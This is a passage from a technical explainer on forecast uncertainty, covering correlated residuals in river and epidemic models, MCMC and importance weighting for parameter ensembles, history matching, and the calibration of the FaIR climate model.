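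King and colleagues give three reasons why forecasts made this way are overconfident. The fit treats the errors in successive totals as independent, so it underestimates parameter uncertainty. A running total is also much smoother than the weekly counts, so the fit greatly underestimates measurement noise, and the forecast band around each curve is too narrow. Finally, a deterministic model leaves out chance events in the epidemic itself (process noise), so the band widens too slowly as the forecast reaches further ahead.

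Their fits to the real Ebola outbreak in West Africa help to separate these causes. For Liberia, the 95 per cent interval for R₀ was 1.7 to 2.2 with weekly counts and 1.9 to 2.1 with running totals, whether the model was deterministic or included chance. In that case, the interval narrowed because of the totals, not the choice of model.

These are confidence intervals, not posterior intervals, but they come from the same kind of likelihood, so with flat priors a posterior ensemble fitted to running totals would be overconfident in much the same way. Subtracting each total from the next easily fixes this by recovering the weekly counts, and King and colleagues advise modellers never to fit to cumulative data. The dependence caused by a river basin's memory is harder to remove.

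### What persistence does to a forecast

Persistent errors can make a forecast more or less precise, depending on what it predicts, and Kavetski and colleagues describe both effects for rivers. If today's simulated flow is too low, tomorrow's probably will be too, so a forecaster who knows today's error can correct for it. But errors of the same sign also add up over a month, so an error model that ignores persistence gives too narrow a range for the month's total.

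In the trend example, the forecast for year 31 is now the fitted line plus 0.7 times the last residual, and its 95 per cent band extends about 1.5 either side, instead of the independent-error model's 2.1. Thirty years after the record ends, the last residual no longer helps, and most of the spread comes from uncertainty in the slope. The band then extends 4.1 either side instead of 2.7.

Suppose the errors in daily flow have a constant standard deviation and a ρ of 0.8. The average error over a 30-day month then has a standard deviation 0.51 times the daily one, nearly three times the 0.18 that independent errors would give. Both assumptions give exactly the same band for any single day in the distant future, so a forecaster who checks only daily bands cannot tell them apart.

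### Estimating the correlation together or afterwards

Estimating ρ jointly with the model's parameters often goes wrong with real rivers, although it is the recommended Bayesian approach and works in tests with artificial data.

Errors in modelled river flow are correlated and are larger in floods, and part of the trouble came from the order in which modellers corrected for these two properties. Evin and colleagues compared both orders. Applying the autoregressive step to the raw residuals carried the huge errors of a flood into the quiet days that followed, and gave very wide bands with many negative flows in two wet catchments. Dividing each residual by its expected size before applying the autoregressive step avoided this. In a third catchment, which is often nearly dry, both versions did poorly.

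Vrugt, de Oliveira and colleagues (2022) confirmed the point on the Leaf River in *On the use of distribution-adaptive likelihood functions*. The 2010 likelihood of Schoups and Vrugt used the raw residuals. When it included a correlation term, its 95 per cent bands were on average about five times as wide as those of a corrected version that rescaled the residuals first.

Evin, Thyer and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of joint versus postprocessor approaches for hydrological uncertainty estimation*, compared two ways of estimating the parameters of a river model and its error model, using daily data from 12 American catchments and two river models. The joint approach estimates all the parameters together. The stepwise approach first fits the river model as if the errors were uncorrelated, then estimates the error size and correlation from the residuals. On artificial data the two approaches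 forecast about equally well. On the real catchments, joint estimation often gave poor predictions with one of the river models, GR4J, because a parameter controlling the total amount of water interacted strongly with the error model's parameters.

Suppose the simulated flow is too high by a constant amount b. With independent errors, this lowers the log-likelihood by about n b²/(2σ²) on average. With AR(1) errors, this penalty is multiplied by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is one-ninth at ρ = 0.8 and about one two-hundredth at ρ = 0.99. As ρ approaches 1, a river model can therefore have the wrong amount of water for years with almost no penalty, and the fit can match day-to-day changes in flow better while matching the total worse.

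Evin and colleagues found the stepwise scheme more robust because it ignores these interactions. Including the correlation in the second step still made next-day forecasts clearly more precise, and the ranges for monthly flow were no longer much too narrow. Kavetski and colleagues recommend the stepwise scheme for practical work.

The scheme's first step assumes independent errors, so the parameter sets in its posterior ensemble are too similar to one another. The artificial-data tests showed that it tends to understate parameter uncertainty. This matters little for a river model with a long record, because its parametric spread is small anyway. In the trend example, however, the scheme would leave the slope's standard deviation at 0.021, and the forecast for 30 years ahead would be much too narrow.

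A crude correction is to raise the first step's likelihood to the power (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so that n readings count as n_eff. For the trend, this gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.050. The correct value is 0.041, so this is somewhat too large, but much closer than the 0.021 obtained without the correction. This method also avoids the interaction with the water balance.

### Correlation that changes with the weather

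Ammann and colleagues suspected that the problem came from assuming one ρ for all conditions. A river model's errors fade slowly in dry weather, when the flow depends on water already in storage, but rain brings new errors that are mostly unrelated to the old ones. They therefore let the memory time τ take one value in dry periods and another during rain.

They tried this on two catchments, the 80-square-kilometre Murg basin in Switzerland and the tiny Maimai basin in New Zealand, with daily, six-hourly and hourly data. They estimated the parameters of each error model jointly with those of the river model. They judged the forecasts partly by reliability, a score that reaches 1 when the observed flows look like random draws from the forecast distributions.

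The error model with constant correlation was the least reliable in more than half of the cases. It did worse as the data became more frequent, and with hourly data it tended to overpredict the total flow by more than 75 per cent. Setting the correlation to zero during rain and estimating it only for dry periods fixed most of these problems. For hourly data on the Murg, this raised reliability from 0.39 to 0.94.

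To check whether interrupting the correlation at any time would have helped, Ammann and colleagues shifted the rainy periods in time, so that the correlation dropped at the wrong moments for the same total duration. The forecasts became poor again, and the estimated memory time for dry periods fell from about 1,400 hours to about 145. This is good evidence that rain breaks the memory of the errors.

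Setting the correlation to zero during rain still leaves a problem, because the simulated flow then fluctuates more than a real river's does. Estimating the wet-weather correlation from the data corrected this and worked well in the small Maimai basin, which responds simply to rain. But on the Murg, reliability fell below 0.5 for the six-hourly and hourly data.

Assuming independent errors did surprisingly well by the reliability score, reaching at least 0.8 in every case, but it got the shape of each simulated record badly wrong. Flashiness, the sum of the step-to-step changes divided by the total flow, was 0.05 for the Murg and 0.13 for Maimai. It was about 0.4 higher in the hourly simulations with independent errors. That would be acceptable to a reservoir operator who wants a band for each hour, but not to someone who uses the simulations to count how often the flow crosses a threshold.

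### Better likelihood, worse forecasts

The corrected likelihoods of Vrugt and colleagues also show the gap between fit and forecast, with two of the error distributions they tested. Vrugt and colleagues fitted HYMOD to five years of daily Leaf River flow, with and without a correlation term, and compared the resulting distributions with the observed flows. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the observed value, and lower is better.

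| Error distribution | Correlation estimated | Log-likelihood of best set | CRPS | Reliability | Bias in total flow (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | −269 | 0.355 | 0.87 | 12% |
| Normal | yes | 639 | 0.436 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Skewed Student's t | no | 104 | 0.333 | 0.97 | 5% |
| Skewed Student's t | yes | 1,428 | 0.438 | 0.79 | 27% |

The correlated versions have a far higher likelihood, and the residuals are certainly correlated. But the forecasts are worse on every other measure in the table, and the best run has more bias in total flow.

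The likelihood and the forecast scores measure different kinds of prediction. The AR(1) likelihood evaluates each day's flow given the actual error of the day before, so the fit favours parameter sets that do well one day ahead. The forecast scores come from simulations that run for years without using any observed flow. Vrugt and colleagues say that one-day-ahead forecasts using the actual residuals would have scored considerably better than any version without correlation, though they do not present those results.

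The comparison also covered only one river and its training period, and it scored each day separately, so the scores don't penalise independent errors for making monthly totals too certain. The result is therefore weak evidence for leaving correlation out, but stronger evidence that the choice should depend on the forecast. The joint AR(1) fit suits forecasts a day or two ahead, while the stepwise scheme is usually safer for long simulations of a river. For long-range projections from short records, where parameter uncertainty dominates, the posterior has to allow for the correlation in some way, and the modeller should check that the fit has not reached a high ρ by biasing the model.

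### How to detect dependence

The easiest test is to plot the residuals against time. Independent residuals scatter on both sides of zero, while correlated ones form long runs with the same sign. The autocorrelation function measures the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on. For n independent residuals, about 95 per cent of the estimated autocorrelations should fall within ±1.96/√n. That limit is 0.36 for the 30 yearly readings and 0.05 for five years of daily flow.

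After fitting an AR(1) model, the modeller should repeat the test on the innovations, because the likelihood now assumes that they are independent. On the Leaf River, the innovations passed this test at every interval once the fit included the correlation. Testing rainy and dry periods separately can also help, since one average ρ can hide two very different values.

A passed test means little when the record is short, because the fitted trend line absorbs part of any slow swing and makes the residuals look less correlated than the errors are. With 30 yearly readings and a true ρ of 0.7, the estimate from the residuals would average around 0.55. This is another reason not to fix ρ at its best estimate.

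The correlation in an AR(1) error model can also fade too quickly. Bos, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of temporal correlated noise on the sea level rate*, found that the model was accurate for yearly sea-level data. For monthly tide-gauge readings and satellite measurements, it understated the uncertainty of the trend by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and sometimes 2. A correlation of 0.5 from month to month implies one of 0.0002 after a year, so an AR(1) model fitted to monthly changes misses swings that last for years. In 13 to 17 per cent of the tide-gauge records, part of the error was a random walk, which has no tendency to return to its starting level. This increased the trend's uncertainty by a further factor of 3 on average.

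Averaging the residuals over longer blocks can reveal such slow errors. If daily residuals were independent, the standard deviation of their yearly averages would be about one-nineteenth that of the daily values. If the yearly averages vary much more than the fitted error model implies, this suggests that the model does not account for some of the dependence between errors.

King and colleagues tested each model they had fitted to the Ebola data as a whole by simulating 500 outbreaks from it and comparing the correlation between successive weeks' cases in the simulations and in the real records. For Guinea and Liberia, the real correlation was higher than in nearly all the simulations, so the real case counts moved more smoothly from week to week. They took this as a warning about the model itself, which assumed that everyone in a country mixes evenly, although the real outbreak moved between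 local hotspots. The model for Sierra Leone passed this test but looked less convincing under stricter ones.

### Dependence across places and variables

Measurements taken at the same time can also share errors. Tide gauges along one coast all respond to the same winds and currents, and neighbouring rain gauges miss the same storms. If every pair of n measurements has a correlation r, their average is worth

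n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent measurements. Ten gauges with r = 0.5 are worth 1.8, and a thousand are worth just under 2. A modeller who multiplies the likelihoods of a thousand grid cells on a map can therefore be far more overconfident than one who ignores the correlation between years. Bos and colleagues treat this spatial correlation as a separate source of uncertainty, to be added to the effect of correlation in time.

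In principle the remedy is the same as before. The general normal likelihood contains a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of residuals, and assuming independence sets the off-diagonal entries to zero. To allow for dependence, the modeller has to give some of them nonzero values, usually with a simple rule such as a correlation that decreases with distance. Without such a rule there are too many entries to estimate, since a thousand residuals form almost half a million pairs.

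Residuals of different variables can also depend on one another. An epidemic model fitted to both cases and hospital admissions uses two records of largely the same infections, so an unusual cluster raises both, and assuming independence can make the posterior too narrow. Errors in two variables can also have opposite signs. The selection of FaIR parameter sets used both surface warming and ocean heat, and a natural swing that moves heat from the deep ocean to the surface raises surface warming and lowers ocean heat. If a parameter raises both variables, these errors partly cancel, and assuming independence makes its posterior too wide.

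## Drawing the ensemble members

Once the modeller has chosen a prior and an error model, one model run gives the relative posterior density of a parameter set. An ensemble needs many sets drawn in proportion to that density, and the modeller does not know in advance which sets are probable. Trying every combination of parameter values is infeasible for most models. *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (Haario, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 20 parameters with 10 values each, a grid of 10²⁰ combinations that would take about 3 trillion years to run at one second each.

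### Why parameters must stay together

In the trend example, the forecaster could draw the level and the slope separately because measuring time from the middle of the record made them independent. Numbering the years from 1 to 30 instead gives the trend as c + b s, where s is the year number and c is the trend's value in year 0. A steeper line then has to start lower to pass through the same data, so c and b are negatively correlated. Their posterior correlation is −0.87 if the errors are independent.

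Individually, c has a standard deviation of 0.37 and b has one of 0.021. If the forecaster draws c and b as pairs, the standard deviation of the lines in year 31 is 0.37, as before. If the forecaster draws each from its own distribution, it doubles to 0.75. In the middle of the record, it rises from 0.18 to 0.50, so many of the lines no longer fit the training data. A published table that gives only a median and a range for each parameter is therefore not enough to rebuild an ensemble.

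Climate models have a physical version of the same problem. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and aerosols, small particles mostly from pollution, cool it. The observed warming fits a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling about as well as an insensitive climate with weak cooling. Very roughly, warming equals the climate's sensitivity multiplied by the sum of the two influences, called forcings and measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Smith and colleagues use about 3.3 W/m² for greenhouse gases, −2.0 to −0.6 W/m² for aerosols, and a warming of about 1.03 °C. The calculations below ignore the slow response of the ocean and several smaller forcings.

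| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity (°C per W/m²) | Warming so far | Warming if greenhouse forcing rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 °C | 2.3 °C |
| −0.6 | 0.38 | 1.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| −0.6 | 0.78 | 2.1 °C | 3.4 °C |
| −2.0 | 0.38 | 0.5 °C | 1.1 °C |

The upper two rows are pairs of parameter values that match the observed warming. The lower two combine values from different pairs, as drawing each parameter separately would, and do not match the record. Including them makes the range of future warming more than three times as wide.

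### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The standard way to draw whole parameter sets is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version goes like this:

1. Start from any plausible parameter set and compute its prior times its likelihood.
2. Propose a new set by adding a small random change to the current one.
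3. Run the model with the proposed set, and divide its prior times likelihood by the current set's.
4. If this ratio is above 1, move to the new set. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current set, even if it is the same as last time, and go back to step 2.

The denominator of Bayes' theorem cancels in the ratio of posterior densities. For the trend, a proposal that makes the best line steeper by 0.03 per year raises the sum of squared residuals by about 2, and the chain accepts it 36 per cent of the time. In the long run, the chain visits parameter sets in proportion to their posterior density. If parameter set A has twice the density of set B, the chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only half of those from A to B, so moves in the two directions balance only when the chain spends twice as long at A.

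Small proposed changes make the chain explore slowly, while large ones mostly land in improbable places, where the chain rejects them and the model runs are wasted. Rejections are more common when parameters compensate for one another, because the probable sets then form a narrow ridge that most random steps leave. Haario and colleagues, who sampled a version of the climate model FaIR with 20 parameters, used an adaptive method that sets the size and direction of its steps using the chain's history.

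The early part of a chain reflects its arbitrary starting point, so modellers discard it as burn-in, or warm-up. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends running at least four chains from widely spread starting points to check that the rest has converged. For each parameter, a statistic called R̂ compares the standard deviation of all the pooled draws with the typical standard deviation within a chain. If the chains have settled on the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1.

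Modellers long accepted R̂ values up to 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version, which uses the ranks of the draws and also checks their distances from the median, detected the problem. They advise using a sample only if this R̂ is below 1.01. Even then, R̂ can be low when all four chains have missed the same region.

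Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so the effective number of draws is smaller than the actual number, as with observations in a correlated record. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and decays geometrically with lag, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 530 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend having more than 400 effective draws before trusting the checks. They also recommend a separate count for the tails, which chains often explore less well than the centre.

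MCMC often needs about 100,000 model runs, according to *Calibrate, Emulate, Sample* (Cleary, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues, 2020). That takes about 28 hours for a model that runs in a second, and 11 years for one that takes an hour.

### Weighting a large prior sample

Another approach is to draw all the parameter sets at the start, usually from the prior, and run the model once with each. The modeller then weights each set by its posterior density divided by its density under the distribution it was drawn from. For draws from the prior, this weight is proportional to the likelihood. The last step, as *Sampling / Importance Resampling* describes, is to draw again from these sets with probability proportional to their weights. The runs do not depend on one another, so the modeller can split them across many computers. The modeller can also reuse them when the data or the error model changes.

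The weakness is waste. The usual measure of it is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each set. If all weights are equal, n_eff is the number of sets, and if one set has all the weight, it is 1.

In the trend example, with flat priors 10 units wide for the level and 2 units per year wide for the slope, 10,000 prior draws are equivalent to only about 24 posterior draws. A 500-member ensemble drawn from them would be mostly copies of a few dozen lines. Each further parameter that the data constrain as tightly as the slope would reduce the number of equivalent draws by another factor of 27. Weighting therefore works best when the data constrain only a few parameters or combinations of parameters.

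Weights can also help repair an ensemble built from separate calibrations. In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency published sea-level projections made by feeding temperatures from FaIR into a sea-level model called BRICK. The agency paired parameter sets from each model's own posterior and treated all the pairs as equally probable. Wong (2026), in *Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions*, objected that some pairs fit the record much better than others, then rebuilt the ensemble with 841 pairs and weighted each by how well it reproduced past sea level with FaIR's temperatures.

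The effective number of pairs was about 420, but only because Wong multiplied every difference in log-likelihood by 0.000128 before converting it to a weight. With that factor, a pair's log-likelihood must be about 5,400 units higher than another's for it to get twice the weight. Without it, a handful of pairs would probably have received nearly all the weight, so either very few of the pairs fit well or the likelihood is far too sharp. Wong's ensemble is better than one with equal weights, but it is still far from a sample of the joint posterior. Calibrating the two models jointly would avoid the problem.

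### Models too slow to run often

When a detailed climate model can be run only a hundred or so times, ensemble Kalman methods make good use of those runs. The modeller runs the model with an ensemble of parameter sets, calculates the covariance between each parameter and each output across the ensemble, and uses these covariances to shift every set towards a better fit. For instance, if members with faster drainage produce higher flood peaks and all the simulated peaks are too low, the update raises the drainage rate. The modeller often needs to repeat these steps only a few times.

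Cleary and colleagues warn that the final spread of such an ensemble is a sound measure of uncertainty only in the Gaussian case, where the model's output is linear in the parameters and the prior and errors are normal. The basic method pulls the members together, so their spread shrinks whatever the posterior looks like. Ensemble Kalman sampling, a variant, adds random noise at each step to keep the members spread out. It reproduces the posterior in the Gaussian case and comes close to it in others.

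Their remedy is to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the slow model, on the Kalman runs. The emulator is a Gaussian process, which interpolates between the runs and estimates its own error. MCMC then takes its 100,000 steps on the emulator, which takes little computation. The number of slow runs stays at around a hundred, and the Kalman step has already placed most of them where the posterior is high. But the emulator is unreliable far from its training runs, so if the Kalman step misses a second region of good fits, the final sample will probably miss it too.

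### History matching

Some modellers prefer to start by ruling parameter sets out. History matching does this with a measure called implausibility:

I(θ)² = (predicted output − observation)² / (emulator variance + observation error variance + model discrepancy variance)

In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) reject parameter sets for which I exceeds 3, since at least 95 per cent of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. They then run the slow model at remaining sets, train a more accurate emulator on the smaller region, and repeat. By a rough estimate, these rounds reduced the region to less than a trillionth of its initial volume in one particle-physics model with 23 parameters.

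When a model has many outputs, the modeller also has to decide how many targets a parameter set may miss. In a model of human papillomavirus, *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024) allowed one output to be far from its target in the early waves, when the emulators were crude, and tightened the rule later.

History matching does not assign probabilities to the parameter sets that survive it, so the surviving region is not a posterior. If a modeller applies the cutoff of 3 to the trend's slope, with no model discrepancy, and treats all surviving slopes as equally probable, their standard deviation is 0.037 per year, compared with 0.021 for the posterior. A good use of history matching is to find the region worth sampling before running MCMC inside it.

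History matching has a clear advantage over methods that produce a posterior. If no parameter set can match the data, the surviving region is empty and the modeller knows that something is wrong, whereas MCMC will still produce a distribution around the least bad sets. History matching also copes well with separate regions of good fits. In another model that Iskauskas and colleagues studied, the good fits for two parameters formed a banana-shaped region with a cluster at each end, and a search for a single best fit could easily have found one cluster and missed the other.

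### How many members are enough

A finite ensemble estimates the forecast distribution with sampling error. For n independent members, the standard error of the mean is the distribution's standard deviation divided by √n. For a percentile it is √(p(1 − p)/n)/f, where p is the probability of falling below that percentile and f is the probability density there. The density is low in the tails, so the errors are large there. The table gives the standard errors for a normal distribution, in units of its standard deviation.

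| Members | Error of the mean | Error of the 95th percentile | Error of the 1-in-100 level | Members expected above the 1-in-100 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 50 |

Fifty members give a usable mean and a rough idea of the spread, but almost no information about the 1-in-100 level, since there is a 60 per cent chance that no member lies above it. Five hundred are adequate for a 90 per cent range, and a planner who needs the 1-in-100 level should have several thousand. The trend's forecast 30 years ahead, with correlated errors, has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the error in the 1-in-100 level would be about 1.1 with 50 members and 0.35 with 500. Distributions with a long upper tail, such as those for sea level, need even more members.

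For MCMC, n is the effective number of draws in the relevant part of the distribution. Extra members reduce only the sampling error, so they cannot correct a posterior that is too narrow.

### From 1.6 million parameter sets to 841

Smith and colleagues' 2024 calibration of FaIR, version 1.4.1, combines a prior sample, a cutoff and weighting. They drew 1.6 million sets of 45 parameters from a prior based partly on fits of FaIR to larger climate models (49 of them for the temperature response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide) and partly on ranges assessed by the IPCC. They preserved the correlations between parameters within each component of FaIR, such as the carbon cycle, but sampled the components independently of each other. A sensitive climate could therefore be paired with any strength of aerosol cooling, and the later steps had to remove the mismatched pairs.

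| Stage | Parameter sets |
|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | 1,600,000 |
| Within 0.17 °C of observed warming | 224,342 |
| Effective number after weighting | 4,356 |
| Kept as the ensemble | 841 |

The cutoff rejects a run if its root-mean-square difference from observed global temperature between 1850 and 2022 exceeds 0.17 °C. Smith and colleagues call this value "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because the surviving runs then have about the same spread in present-day warming as the IPCC's assessment. Each run included random natural variability, which can match the observed variability only by chance. Runs with small fluctuations therefore pass more easily, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the final ensemble may vary too little from year to year.

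They then weighted the remaining members so that the ensemble matched eight target distributions at once. Three come from observations: recent warming, the heat the Earth has taken up since 1971, and the carbon dioxide concentration in 2022. The other five are IPCC assessments. Two describe how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, one in the long run and one while concentrations are still rising, and three describe aerosol forcing.

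Weighting cannot create parameter sets that the prior lacks. The IPCC's range for the response to rising concentrations starts at 1.2 °C, but few prior sets gave a response that low, so the ensemble's range starts at 1.31 °C.

Smith and colleagues advise keeping at least about 500 members, but no more than about a fifth of the effective number of posterior samples. With 841 members, common percentiles fall exactly on a single member, because 841 is one more than 840, which has many divisors. The 5th percentile, for example, is the 43rd member from the bottom.

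#### The same constraints with different emissions

FaIR also requires historical emissions as input. Smith and colleagues repeated the calibration with the older emissions data that the IPCC had used. Although the climate constraints were similar, the researchers called the resulting projections "very different". In a scenario with very rapid emission cuts, median peak warming was 1.69 °C with the updated emissions and 1.57 °C with the older ones.

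An anonymous referee of Smith and colleagues' paper pointed out that the two sets of projections also used different future emissions, so the parameters could not fully explain the difference between them. The published version includes a fairer test, which keeps the older calibration but updates the emissions to 2022. This change alone made low-emission scenarios warmer and high-emission ones cooler, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the emissions used in the forecast.

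The parameters did change, though. FaIR's lifetime for methane in 1750 was 16.8 years with the updated emissions and 10.0 years with the older ones. Methane emissions rise less in the updated record, so the gas has to stay in the air longer for the model to match the observed concentration. Smith and colleagues suspect that the updated record understates real emissions, in which case the long lifetime partly compensates for the missing emissions.

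#### The 2026 calibration

Version 1.6, released in 2026, uses newer historical data but keeps the same design, with 1.6 million prior sets, eight targets and 841 members. According to *fair calibration data*, the cutoff is now 0.19 °C. Gohar, Mathison and colleagues list the same value for two version 1.5 calibrations in *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C*. The new release still fixes methane's lifetime at its best estimate, so the members do not include the uncertainty that the two emissions records revealed. It also comes with a warning that the newest calibration is not always the best for a given purpose.

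Version 1.6 does not constrain future warming, unlike the *FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set*, which the IPCC used in 2021. The members of that set had to reproduce a distribution of future warming similar to the IPCC's own projections, so the set's agreement with those projections was not evidence for either.

#### Is it a posterior?

Smith and colleagues call the 841 sets a posterior, which is right in a broad sense because the sets began as draws from a prior and were then removed or reweighted using evidence. But no single likelihood for a single body of data would give this result. The cutoff treats a run that misses the temperature record by 0.10 °C and one that misses it by 0.17 °C as equally good, although the later weighting may separate them. If the errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.10 °C, the first run would be about 10⁷¹ times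 as likely as the second. Neither treatment is right for the temperature record, because its errors are correlated.

Some evidence also counts more than once. Observed warming is used in the cutoff and again as a target, and the IPCC had already used it to assess climate sensitivity. Total aerosol forcing is the sum of the other two aerosol targets. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), which includes a small test with FaIR, treats overlapping constraints as independent and acknowledges that this probably makes them look modestly stronger than they are. Double counting narrows an ensemble, while a loose cutoff widens it, and nobody has shown which effect is larger here.

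The 841 members are most safely read as parameter sets jointly consistent with the observed record and the IPCC's judgement. This suits their main use, projecting many emissions scenarios on a common basis. It also means that the ensemble's 90 per cent range for long-run sensitivity, 2.0 to 5.0 °C, is the IPCC's range by construction. If the IPCC's upper end is too low, the warmest members will be too cool.

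## Running the members forward

The scatter in the forecast depends on how strongly the forecast responds to each parameter and on how the parameters' errors are correlated. A wide scatter in the parameters therefore does not always produce a wide scatter in the forecast, and even a small scatter in the parameters can produce a very wide one.

### The linear approximation

For small changes in the parameters, most forecasts change nearly in proportion. If f(θ) is the forecast from parameter set θ, and θ̂ is the best set, then

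f(θ) ≈ f(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

The vector g holds the sensitivities, which are the changes in the forecast per unit change in each parameter. The variance of this expression over the posterior is

parametric variance ≈ gᵀΣg

where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix. For two parameters with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, it becomes

g₁²s₁² + g₂²s₂² + 2 r g₁g₂s₁s₂

In the trend example, the forecast's sensitivity is 1 to the level and t to the slope, and the formula is exact because the model is linear. Ten years after the record ends, t is 24.5, so the parametric standard deviation is √(1/30 + 24.5²/2247.5) = 0.55, three times its mid-record value of 0.18. With correlated errors (ρ = 0.7), the ten-year value is 1.07.

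Larger models need a numerical estimate of g. The modeller changes one parameter slightly, typically by 1 per cent, reruns the model, and divides the change in the forecast by the change in the parameter. GMDSI's *FOSM*, a tutorial for groundwater modellers, does this for 65 parameters, which takes 66 runs. The formula contains no observed values, so a modeller can also use it to estimate, before taking a measurement, how much that measurement would narrow a forecast.

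### What the training data did not test

A poorly known parameter adds almost nothing to the spread if the forecast barely responds to it. Two of the tutorial's parameters scale the recharge, the water that seeps down into the aquifer, at different places. The training data barely constrained either one, reducing their standard deviations only from 0.1505 to 0.1498 and 0.1503. One forecast, the time a particle takes to travel through the aquifer, is about 220 times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second. The first contributes a large part of that forecast's uncertainty, and the second contributes almost none.

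The streamflow data could hardly have constrained the first parameter, because changing it by one prior standard deviation alters the simulated flow at the gauge by about 40 units, while the tutorial assumes errors with a standard deviation of 200.

Uncertainties can also cancel when parameters are correlated. The SIR model of an epidemic divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, with a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ. If nearly everyone is susceptible at first, infections grow at the rate β − γ, so early case counts constrain the difference much better than either rate. Suppose β and γ have posterior means of 0.4 and 0.3 per day, standard deviations of 0.1 per day, and a correlation of 0.98. The growth rate has a sensitivity of 1 to β and −1 to γ, so its variance is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0196 = 0.0004. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.02 per day, a fifth of the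 standard deviation of either rate.

The same posterior is much less useful for forecasting how the epidemic ends. It includes the pairs β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.6, γ = 0.5. Cases grow at 0.1 per day in both members, doubling every seven days, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. But the share of people who are eventually infected depends on the ratio β/γ, which is 2 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second. The first epidemic infects 80 per cent of the population and the second 31 per cent. The early data do not constrain changes that raise both rates by the same amount, and those changes dominate the uncertainty in the later forecast.

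Adding the right kind of data can reduce parameter uncertainty. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) fitted growth and epidemic models to simulated outbreaks and measured each parameter's uncertainty by the ratio between the ends of its confidence interval. Fitting to counts of infectious and recovered people as well as new cases made the estimate of the recovery rate much more certain.

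Forecasts of different quantities depend on the parameters in different ways, so the same posterior can give a precise forecast of one quantity and a vague forecast of another. Jordan, Scorah and colleagues, in *Quantitative evaluation of the influence of rainfall runoff model parameter uncertainty*, sampled posterior parameter sets for eight river catchments in Australia. For the inflow to Lake Wartook, the 90 per cent interval for mean annual flow was within 7 per cent of the median. For the share of days with less than one megalitre of inflow, which a reservoir manager would need when planning for droughts, the interval ran from 0 to 33 per cent.

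Some modellers argue that parameters hardly matter in themselves. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, call a model "sloppy" if it is vastly more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. Their model of how cells respond to a growth factor has 48 parameters, fitted to 68 data points, and its sensitivities differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Fitting the data together leaves uncertainty mainly in the combinations that have little effect on the model, so predictions can still be precise. Measuring each parameter separately gives uncorrelated errors, which do not cancel, so the predictions are often worse.

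*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* concludes that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. This is good advice when the forecast depends on the same parameter combinations as the training data. It can fail otherwise, as in the two epidemics above, where a combination that barely affects the early counts can determine the final size.

### How the spread grows with lead time

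For a trend, the parametric spread grows steadily with distance from the middle of the record.

| Time of forecast | Parametric standard deviation, independent errors | Parametric standard deviation, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-record | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 1 year after the record | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 10 years after | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| 30 years after | 0.96 | 1.85 |
| 100 years after | 2.42 | 4.66 |

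Far from the record, uncertainty in the level hardly matters, and the spread is close to the slope's standard deviation times the distance from mid-record. The variance of the errors around each line stays at 1. Parametric variance exceeds it about 32 years after the record ends if the errors are independent, but after only 8 years if they are correlated. A forecaster who ignores the correlation would therefore also expect parameter uncertainty to become the main source of variance much later than it does.

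In a river model, the effect of a parameter set stays bounded because water drains out of storage. Given the same weather, the parametric spread is usually about as wide ten years ahead as one year ahead, and it depends more on whether the season is wet or dry than on how far ahead the forecast is.

### Exponential growth and other curved responses

The linear formula becomes unreliable when the response is curved. For example, an outbreak might have 100 new cases a day and the growth rate r from the epidemic example, with a mean of 0.10 per day and a standard deviation of 0.02. If r stays constant over time, the daily count after h days is 100 × exp(rh). A normal distribution for r then gives a lognormal distribution for the count, with a long upper tail.

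| Days ahead | Run at the mean growth rate | Mean of the ensemble | 95% range of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 272 | 277 | 184–402 |
| 30 | 2,009 | 2,405 | 620–6,510 |
| 60 | 40,300 | 82,900 | 3,840–424,000 |

At 30 days, the range extends 4,500 cases above the central run but only 1,400 below it. The linear formula gives a standard deviation of 30 × 2,009 × 0.02 = 1,205, which gives a symmetric range from about −350 to 4,370 cases. The lower end of that range is impossible, and the upper end is a third too low.

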